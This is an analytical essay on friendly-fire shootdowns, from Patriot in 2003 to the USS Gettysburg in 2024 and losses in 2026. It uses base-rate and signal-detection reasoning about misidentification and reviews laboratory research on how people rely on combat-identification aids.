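Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* explains how interference between two radars can make one of them detect a missile that doesn't exist. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from a neighbouring radar bounces off the same aircraft and arrives slightly later, the first radar can register it as an echo from something farther away. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond puts this false target about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, because the pulse travels 30 kilometres in that time and the radar halves the distance to allow for the return trip. For certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, the false target appears to have the height, speed and rate of descent of a short-range ballistic missile. Postol offers this as a guess, but it fits the Army's finding, described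 in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, that interference may have contributed to the shootdown.

If interference was the cause, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same disturbance could have produced a false track on both. Ralston's warning about data networks that repeat earlier sightings also applies to radars that disturb each other.

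It is unclear whether a check would have saved the aircraft. Riggs reports that an operator could tell an aircraft from a missile by calling up the track's speed, but that the interceptors had left before anybody did so. If Postol is right, the ghost's speed would have looked like a missile's anyway. Still, there is some evidence that a check could have helped. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the other F/A-18 in the flight also turned into a missile symbol on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That crew had more time, and its officers held their fire to examine the flight data despite an order to launch.

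### What a missile label was worth

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects. Given this ratio, Bayes' rule or simple counting can show how reliable a missile label could have been.

Nobody has published the rate at which Patriot mislabelled aircraft as missiles, so the rates used here and below are assumptions. If Patriot labelled all nine missiles correctly and mislabelled one in every 10,000 sorties as a missile, the 41,000 sorties would produce about four false labels, and 9/(9 + 4.1), or 69%, of all missile labels would be correct. If it mislabelled one sortie in 1,000, there would be 41 false labels, and only 18% of missile labels would be correct.

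| Assumed rate of false missile labels | Expected false labels | Share of missile labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 41,000 sorties | 1 | 90% |
| 1 per 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 18% |
| 1 per 100 sorties | 410 | 2% |

For 90% of its missile labels to be correct, Patriot could have made only one false missile label in the whole war. The evidence would have needed a likelihood ratio of 41,000, meaning that it was 41,000 times more probable from a missile than from a friendly sortie. The best combination of reports in Ralston's invented example had a likelihood ratio of 270, which at this base rate would give about a 6% probability of a missile.

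US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 82% of their targets were hostile. The two mistakes occurred over 41,000 sorties, a rate of one per 20,500, but hostile missiles were so rare compared with friendly sorties that almost a fifth of the engagements were friendly fire. With only 11 engagements, the underlying share of friendly fire could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

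Patriot's missile labels seem to have been wrong far more often than its shots were. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, some of them before the invasion. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, one battery had fifteen on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its command post and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, about 4% of the missile labels were correct. Crews, commanders and the rules of engagement must then have kept nearly all the false labels from leading to a shot.

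The number of missiles is uncertain too. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, some of them out of Patriot's range. If Patriot had correctly labelled all 23, the 69% in the example would rise to 85% and the 18% to 36%.

For the Tornado, even the 4,000-to-1 ratio understates how unlikely the label was to be correct, because the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile and all nine successful engagements were of ballistic missiles. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force was not flying. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Postol concludes that there was never a reason to fire at an airplane. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every such label was wrong, and any that remained under better criteria would also have been wrong.

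All these figures are known only in hindsight. Before the war, according to Riggs, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala. A crew that believed this had good reason to take a missile symbol seriously, and nobody could have given them the true ratio in advance. But someone could have revised the estimate as the days passed with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

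### One in 10,000 of what?

The example counts each sortie once, but several batteries may observe the same sortie and classify it separately. The Defense Science Board puts the number of Patriot fire units at about 60 and the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If each unit observed every sortie once, there would be 2.46 million observations, and one false label per 10,000 observations would produce 246 false labels instead of four. With nine missiles, each labelled once, the share of missile labels that are correct would fall from 69% to under 4%. Keeping it at 69% would require an error rate of one per 600,000 observations.

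Changing the unit of counting doesn't distort the share if the change applies to both missiles and aircraft. If all 60 batteries also labelled each missile, there would be 540 correct labels, and the share would return to 69%. But a short-range missile flies for only a few minutes, probably in view of few batteries, while aircraft cross the region every day.

The figure of 2.46 million also overstates the number of separate chances for error. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts 54 batteries spread over eight countries, and no battery could cover the whole region. Repeated observations are not independent either, since an aircraft with a dead transponder will not answer any battery that queries it. An error rate of one in 10,000 in a test report is therefore of little use to a commander until somebody specifies whether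 it is per flight, per radar track or per individual look at a track.

### Faulty equipment or misplaced trust

Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to its transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it also listed other contributory factors. These included the classification criteria, rules of engagement that were "not robust enough" to protect a misclassified aircraft, and training that had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The board also criticised the air routes, which had been planned without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

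The Defense Science Board looked at the whole campaign and put more weight on the links between systems. Radars, ships and surveillance aircraft could not reliably share their tracks or work out which tracks referred to the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for this war. It would have suited heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has no time to examine each target and most missile labels are likely to be right.

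Hawley traces the mismatch to Patriot's design. An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A missile that Safeguard missed could have destroyed a city, and there was little friendly traffic to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where the base rate and the consequences of error are different. In terms of the cost formula, the Army moved a decision rule to a setting with a different threshold.

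Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that crew training did not incorporate the warnings. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors but never tested whether they could. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot appeared to have done well against Iraqi missiles, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" that remained.

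These explanations are compatible, but some cover more of the record than others. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but probably not the F/A-18 if the batteries were tracking a ghost, because the aircraft's reply would have belonged to another track. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved the F/A-18 either, since the computer had classified the track as a ballistic missile. Hawley's explanation, that people had learned to treat a fallible label as a fact, covers both cases and explains why known errors went uncorrected for years.

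Turning this explanation into a remedy is harder. Hawley considers people very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening at the right moment, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for that job. The general who asked for the study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Later laboratory experiments tested whether telling people how reliable a system is helps them decide when to trust it. Nobody could have told a Patriot crew this in 2003, because nobody had worked out what share of missile labels was correct in the conditions in Iraq.

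### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did no harm. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

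The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning in the Tornado for every type of IFF failure. Britain could not rewrite Patriot's criteria. On that subject, the Ministry of Defence's published recommendations were only to give the American investigators the full report and have British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

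By December 2004, the US Army had added satellite radio to battalion command posts and changed the software to better classify tracks and match tracks of the same object. It later tested another software package and a new command centre meant to give more people a view of the air picture before anyone fired. Hawley's team observed the test in 2006 and found that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The team also found that the test crews had not met their training objectives, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem lay in the software.

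Training now includes incidents like those in Iraq, and instructors teach crews to question the computer's classification. But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

A later Army manual, which Brookings describes, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and typically use the automatic one. The rule depends on how the computer classifies the target, so an aircraft that it misclassifies as a missile can still be engaged in automatic mode. In 2003, the crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 both saw missile symbols.

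## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and the friendly-fire losses of 2026

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. An IFF failure contributed, as one had to the loss of the Tornado in 2003, but this time the fault was in the ship's equipment, not the aircraft's transponder.

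The Navy released its heavily redacted investigation a year later, and journalists who read it have published most of the available detail. None of their accounts mentions a machine-learned classifier or a percentage threshold. The case matters here because the IFF signal is an example of evidence that becomes less reliable when the equipment behind it deteriorates, while people who don't know about the fault keep interpreting it as before.

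### Unknown contacts near the carrier

The Truman and its escorts had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group attacking ships there. The Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence but had arrived only on 18 December, according to Air Force Times. It took no part in planning the air strikes the carrier launched on 21 December, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, and the air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit.

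The strikes began at about 5 p.m. GMT. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the group was without Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share tracks and report their own positions. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the jets to defend the group. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official who said the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones.

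The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists several things that went wrong as the jets returned: a change of watch in the combat information centre (the room from which the crew directs the ship's weapons), a helicopter landing that reduced the ship's radar coverage, a radar fault on the early-warning aircraft overhead, and a malfunction in the ship's IFF. The new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the team concluded that they were cruise missiles.

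The Gettysburg fired the first of two missiles shortly before 11:26 p.m. GMT. It destroyed an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft, moments after the two crew members ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. AP reports that the ship stopped this missile just before impact, while the aircrew described seeing its motor burn out. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to cease fire.

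### What a missing reply is worth

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes the traditional rule that an aircraft has to prove it is friendly. If it fails, a crew will almost certainly judge it hostile and engage it. The rule is reasonable as long as friendly aircraft almost always manage to identify themselves.

An example with assumed rates shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose there is one hostile contact for every 100 friendly ones, and hostile contacts never reply to IFF. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, there will be two silent friends and one silent enemy, so a silent contact is hostile about one time in three. If 40% fail to reply, there will be 40 silent friends and still only one silent enemy, so a silent contact is hostile one time in 41. With f as the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply,

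P(hostile | no reply) = 1 / (1 + 100f)

The screen looks the same in both cases, but the likelihood ratio of a missing reply has fallen from 50 to 2.5. This is a concept shift, a change in what the reading means, so correcting for a new base rate would not help.

Even with working equipment, a missing reply would not be enough to reach a 90% threshold. At one hostile per 100 friends, the combined evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 900. If the missing reply contributes a factor of 50, the other evidence has to contribute a factor of 18. If it contributes only 2.5, the other evidence has to contribute 360, which is more than all four sensors together could provide in Ralston's invented example. The jet's flight path may not have helped much either, since a landing aircraft and an anti-ship missile can both descend towards the carrier.

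The crew could also recognise friends through Link 16, over which participating aircraft regularly broadcast their position and identity. An aircraft missing from both Link 16 and IFF looks much more suspicious than one missing from IFF alone. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the Gettysburg had deficiencies in both systems (*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). The table keeps the assumption of one hostile per 100 friends. It also assumes that hostile contacts never appear on either system and that friendly aircraft go missing from each system independently and at the same rate.

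| Share of friends missing from each system (assumed) | Chance that a contact missing from one system is hostile | Chance that a contact missing from both is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 96% |
| 10% | 9% | 50% |
| 40% | 2% | 6% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

When both systems work, a crew ordered to act if a contact is more than 90% likely to be hostile could fire on one missing from both. If both systems fail for 40% of friendly contacts, a contact missing from both has a 6% chance of being hostile. If a single fault on the ship disables both systems, the chance stays at about 2%.

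A broken transponder silences one friendly aircraft, but a fault in the ship's equipment may make every friendly aircraft within range appear silent at once. A second silent jet therefore does not confirm that the first was part of an attack.

Watchstanders told the investigators that the IFF failures were intermittent, so an average failure rate is a poor guide. Suppose the equipment is down 40% of the time and misses 2% of friends the rest of the time. On average it misses about 41% of friends, and a silent contact is hostile about one time in 42. But the chance is one in three while the equipment is working and one in 101 while it is down. Knowing whether the IFF is working right now helps a crew more than knowing its exact average reliability over the deployment. The crew can check by querying an aircraft whose identity is already certain. If that aircraft doesn't reply either, the crew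 should stop treating silence as a sign of an enemy.

The ratio of one hostile contact to 100 friends is also an assumption, and probably low for a night when missiles and drones were arriving. Even with one hostile per ten friends, the chance that a silent contact is hostile still falls from 83% to 20% as the failure rate rises from 2% to 40%.

But the crew also believed that the jets had landed, so it underestimated how many friendly aircraft were in the air. This mistake may have done as much harm as believing that the IFF worked. If the crew assumed there was only one friendly aircraft for every hostile contact, a silent contact would seem 98% likely to be hostile with working IFF and still 71% likely with the 40% failure rate. So even a crew that knew about the fault could have remained fairly confident that it was looking at missiles.

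### Equipment, training and the decision to fire

The Navy's explanation is mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too few opportunities for integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF.

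Plenty of evidence supports this explanation. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. An official from the strike group told the investigators that there had been no chance to try something, see it fail and try something else. The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and they put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

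The equipment faults are well documented too. Watchstanders described out-of-date IFF returns on their displays, missing replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted form of IFF), and replies that the system failed to match with tracks from the group's shared radar network. Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. A Navy officer told reporters that the underlying IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF malfunction or with the passages that TWZ quotes.

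The finding closest to the worked example is that the crew acted on an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This shows that they misjudged the state of the equipment, but not how much weight they gave to the missing replies. The press accounts also don't report how many friendly aircraft were in the air or what share of them failed to reply. The idea that the crew kept trusting a missing reply as evidence after it had become unreliable is therefore an interpretation. It fits the finding, but so would a crew that looked mainly at the radar track and hardly considered IFF.

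The interpretation also doesn't explain some of that night's failures. According to the investigation, "multiple data points" indicated that the jets were friendly, so a better-coordinated team might have recognised them even with the IFF down. A faulty IFF doesn't explain why almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The Navy's emphasis on backup and cohesion explains these failures much better.

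The two explanations overlap. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. People can rely too heavily on a system they once had good reason to trust if it has become worse and nobody has told them. If the new operators had been warned at the change of watch that the IFF was unreliable, they would have known to discount a missing reply. The lack of that warning can be described as a failure of either equipment reporting or teamwork.

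The investigators held the captain responsible partly because the captain could have understood and mitigated both the equipment faults and the crew's lack of proficiency. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, also accepted some responsibility for not assessing the combined risk of poor equipment and limited proficiency. The Navy has introduced 15 training initiatives alongside the software repairs. The repairs should make a missing reply informative again, but only training and reporting can help a crew when the next fault appears.

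### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war with Iran. US Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, a tally that includes losses reported in September, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire, based on Central Command's report.

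New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* goes further than the official statements and discusses the losses as a possible failure of Patriot's software, though it acknowledges that it is unclear why the software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile. *United States F-15C/E Fleet Update* (2026) repeats unofficial reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets, probably with heat-seeking missiles. If so, Patriot did not fire at them, which may be why the supposed confusion is hard to explain. That account is also weakly sourced, and neither version supports conclusions about classifiers or their thresholds.

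Even less is known about the most recent loss. A US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, and rescuers recovered the pilot, who had ejected. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command first explained the loss publicly two days later. The command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces in the area.

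Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that a crew misidentified the jet, or that a weapon aimed at a drone homed in on the wrong object. Only the first would be an identification error. The full investigation is still under way.

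## Combat-identification experiments on stated reliability

The watch that took over on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty, and the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their system. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether it helps to tell people how often an identification aid is wrong. People who know an aid's true reliability generally rely on it more sensibly than people who have to guess, although they often adjust their reliance too little. Showing people the aid's confidence in each case has had less consistent results.

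### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Many of these experiments use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell enemies from friends from how readily the person shoots. Suppose a soldier shoots at 84% of enemies (the hit rate) and 16% of friends (the false-alarm rate). A more cautious soldier with equally good eyes would shoot at fewer of both. The theory assumes that the evidence for "enemy" varies along a scale, with one normal curve for friends and another, further up the scale, for enemies. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

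d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. Here z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, so d′ is 2. The response criterion is the strength of evidence at which the person says "enemy":

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 lies halfway between the two curves, and a higher one means more caution. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian military research, notes that the share of targets and the payoffs determine the best criterion for a given task. Comparing costs as in the firing formula, the soldier should shoot when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

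β = (share of friends / share of enemies) × (L_false / L_miss)

which puts the best criterion at c = ln β / d′.

The Canadian researchers simulated a rifle-mounted aid that sends a laser query to the target. If the target is a friendly soldier, a transponder on the soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The reliability of an "unknown" answer is the share of "unknown" answers for which the target is an enemy. This share is called precision when describing classifiers, and it becomes the base rate for the soldier's next decision.

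If a commander considers shooting a friend nine times as bad as missing an enemy, that is equivalent to ordering a soldier to shoot only when more than 90% sure the target is an enemy. In this example, the soldier has a d′ of 2, gets an "unknown" answer and has to judge the rest by eye.

| Share of "unknown" targets that are hostile | Likelihood ratio needed from the soldier's own eyes | Unknown enemies shot | Unknown friends shot |
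|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 46% | 2% |
| 60% | 6 | 54% | 3% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 72% | 8% |
| 90% | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The soldier's eyesight and orders are the same in every row, and only the reliability of the aid differs. A soldier who doesn't know how reliable the aid is cannot choose the right row.

### Relying on an aid that makes mistakes

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had 91 college students look for camouflaged soldiers in slides of Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma. Some worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of reliability, misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was more common than disuse (ignoring it when it was right).

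This sounds like excessive trust, but a perfect decision-maker might show the same pattern. Suppose a person can tell right advice from wrong advice with a d′ of 2, knows the aid's reliability and considers both errors equally bad. The best criterion then gives these rates:

| How often the aid is right | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 2% |
| 75% | 33% | 6% |
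| 60% | 21% | 11% |

Someone who sensibly defers to a good aid when unsure will accept many of its rare mistakes. So to show that people rely on an aid too much, an experimenter has to compare their criterion with the best possible one.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at simulated figures, sometimes unaided and sometimes with a rifle-mounted identification aid. The reliability of the aid's "unknown" answers varied during the experiment, and the researchers told half of the participants what it was. They measured reliance by how far the participants' criterion moved when the aid's reliability changed. The informed participants adjusted their criterion more appropriately than the others did.

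The uninformed participants had trouble working out the aid's reliability for themselves. According to Bryant, those who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief and reliance were not closely related. Bryant infers that trust links belief to reliance. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a weak direct relationship, so it is better evidence that disclosure helps than of how it helps.

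Laboratory aids differ from real prototypes, for example in whether the soldier has to switch the aid on. The researchers also tested the effect of these differences and found that they changed how much participants trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace observing participants' behavior.

A further experiment compared ways of displaying the reliability figure. One display used a graphical element that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a continuous proportion. Each could be part of the symbol that identified the target or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability display was part of the symbol, and they told friends from enemies better when it broke up and dimmed. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson developed this work in *Beyond Identity*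 (2011). The improvement in telling friends from enemies is a little surprising, because a general reliability figure doesn't indicate whether a particular target is a friend or an enemy. Perhaps a display that soldiers can read at a glance leaves them more time to look at the target.

Even well-informed people may adjust their criterion too little. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* describes an experiment in which 28 soldiers had an aid that highlighted human figures in a virtual environment. The aid was more likely to detect enemies in some conditions and friends in others, so the highlighting was a clue to identity. The soldiers shifted their criterion in the right direction but not as far as the calculation required, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". The aid helped them detect targets, especially at night.

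Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports that the Canadian researchers told soldiers in such simulations how reliable the aid was, usually between 50% and 100%, and which kind of target it was more likely to detect. Hollands said that informed participants were more likely to identify targets in line with the aid's bias. Jamieson concluded that designers could work on communicating an aid's reliability "instead of trying to make it perfect", which is sensible if the figure they communicate is correct.

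### Expected threats and unreliable cues

A person's criterion also depends on what they expect to meet. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. Before some blocks of trials, they read a warning of a general threat in the area. The warning made them more likely to report hostile contacts. It didn't significantly improve their detection of real enemies, and it slightly increased the share of friends and neutrals they mistook for enemies. These results are consistent with a lower criterion and no improvement in telling enemies from others. The lower criterion may be right if the warning is true, but an outdated warning only adds false alarms.

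Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, changed the reliability of the cues themselves. Participants normally told friends from enemies by uniform, equipment, behaviour and an identification system. In some blocks, a few friends had a feature that usually indicated an enemy, or the reverse. Participants still told the two sides apart equally well, but they lowered their criterion slightly when enemies had uncertain features and raised it by much more when friends did. Their false-alarm rate stayed about the same, but they shot fewer enemies in some blocks.

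Bryant's project summary, dated four months before the full report, contradicts it by stating that false alarms rose when friends had features typical of enemies. The full report deals with this experiment alone. If the full report is correct, the participants protected their friends by letting more enemies go. A classifier with a fixed threshold would not have made this trade by itself, because if friendly vehicles began to look like hostile ones, their scores would rise and more of them would pass the threshold.

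### Equal reliability, different errors

Aids with the same reliability figure can make very different kinds of mistakes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 adults search sonar images for naval mines. In two of the blocks, an aid drew a box around anything it took for a mine. It was right on 83% of images in both blocks, but the researchers changed the balance of its errors between blocks. Each block had 50 images with a mine and 50 without.

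| Setting of the aid | Mines found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct | Same share if 1% of images contain a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 6% |
| More false alarms | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 4% |

Half of the images in this laboratory contained a mine, so a commander told that the aid was "83% reliable" would be nearly right to take that as the chance that an alert was correct. On a stretch of seabed where only one image in a hundred contains a mine, more than nine in ten alerts would be false at either setting, even though the aid would detect mines just as well.

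The researchers told half of the participants about the change in the false-alarm rate. Those who weren't told followed the aid and reported mines more readily when it gave more false alarms. The informed participants kept a steadier criterion for reporting mines and trusted the aid more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

Participants were no more accurate with the aid than without it. They were right on 84% of images in their second unaided block, and on 81% and 82% with the aid. If a person and an aid of this quality made independent errors, a user who combined their judgments perfectly could be right about 90% of the time. Their errors were probably not independent, though, because a blurred image is hard for both.

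The wording of the disclosure may also have confused people. Informed participants were told to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the trials without a mine. False alarms occurred on only 12% or 6% of all trials, so a participant who took the wording literally would have expected twice as many as there were. Patriot's error rates could be misread in the same way.

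The balance of errors also matters to the engineer who sets the aid's threshold. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed an automatic detector and the person who checks its alerts as a single system. They showed that the best threshold for the detector alone can make the combined system worse, because the person has limited time and reacts to the number and quality of the alerts.

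Suppose the mine detector scans 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a mine. At its more liberal setting it flags 90 mines and 2,376 harmless images, and at its stricter setting it flags 78 mines and 1,188 harmless images. Even if missing a mine is the main worry, the stricter setting can be better, because the liberal one gives the operator about twice as many alerts to check. If the operator has to hurry and so recognises only 80% of the flagged mines instead of 95%, the liberal setting leads to 72 confirmed mines and the stricter one to 74. These recognition rates are invented, and an engineer could measure the real ones only by testing the detector with its operator.

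Citing Sorkin and Woods, Spain (2009) adds in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* that it matters whether the operator can see the raw data. An operator with a clear sonar image can check an alert, but one with an unreadable image, or with only a symbol on a screen, has little to go on except the aid's advice and reputation.

### A confidence figure for each case

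A reliability figure is an average over many cases. A soldier who knows that an aid is right 75% of the time still can't tell whether the current target is an easy one that the aid almost always gets right or a hard one on which it is nearly guessing. A classifier's score applies to a single case, so a soldier could use it to distinguish the two, provided that the score is calibrated.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reviews earlier experiments with confidence scores, whose results conflict. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw its current confidence always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether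 an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that expressed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1. None of these formats helped people use the aid better.

The experiment in the 2024 paper tested confidence labels in a military planning task. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. An aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the aid was also labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had explained meant 90% and 60%.

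The students who saw the labels were no more accurate, faster or more trusting than those who did not. They did pay attention to the labels, though. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, whether right or wrong. In signal detection terms, the label changed their criterion but not their sensitivity. Showing students how the aid had reached its recommendation did improve their sensitivity. They accepted more of its right advice, although they were no better at rejecting its wrong advice.

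The lack of a net benefit is less surprising given how little the labels could have helped. If both errors are equally bad, a person with no other information should accept any advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. Both labels are above 50%, so on their own they would never change the decision. They can help only people who combine them with their own judgement. An ideal decision-maker with a d′ of 2 would be right 87.3% of the time knowing only the overall reliability of 75%, and 88.8% of the time with the labels. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of 1.5 percentage points, especially since real people would achieve only part of it.

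The same labels would be far more valuable under an order to act only above 90%. An aid that is right 75% of the time never meets that threshold on its own. With calibrated labels, half of its recommendations reach 90% and the rest clearly do not. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing scores to people who must apply a high threshold, such as one set by a commander's order.

Misreading the scores is a more serious problem. In Spain's experiment, 115 participants looked for hidden military targets in simulated radar images with an aid that gave its diagnosis with a stated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. Spain told some participants that the aid was an expert system and others that it was a novice. Participants trusted the aid more and followed it more often when its stated confidence was higher, particularly when the images were poor. They also produced more false alarms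 when its stated confidence was higher and when it was described as an expert.

Spain concluded that participants judged the confidence ratings by rough analogy instead of analysing what they implied, so they trusted the aid inappropriately when its confidence was low. Taken literally, 25% confidence in a yes-or-no diagnosis means the opposite answer is three times as likely to be right, but people seem to read it as a weak recommendation. A commander who reads a score of 0.9 as "very sure" rather than "wrong one time in ten" makes the same kind of mistake at the high end of the scale.

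More recent experiments give little reason to expect that warnings and prompts will solve the problem. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed uninhabited vehicles with an aid. When their trust in the aid was inappropriate, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but showing the aid's reasoning again did.

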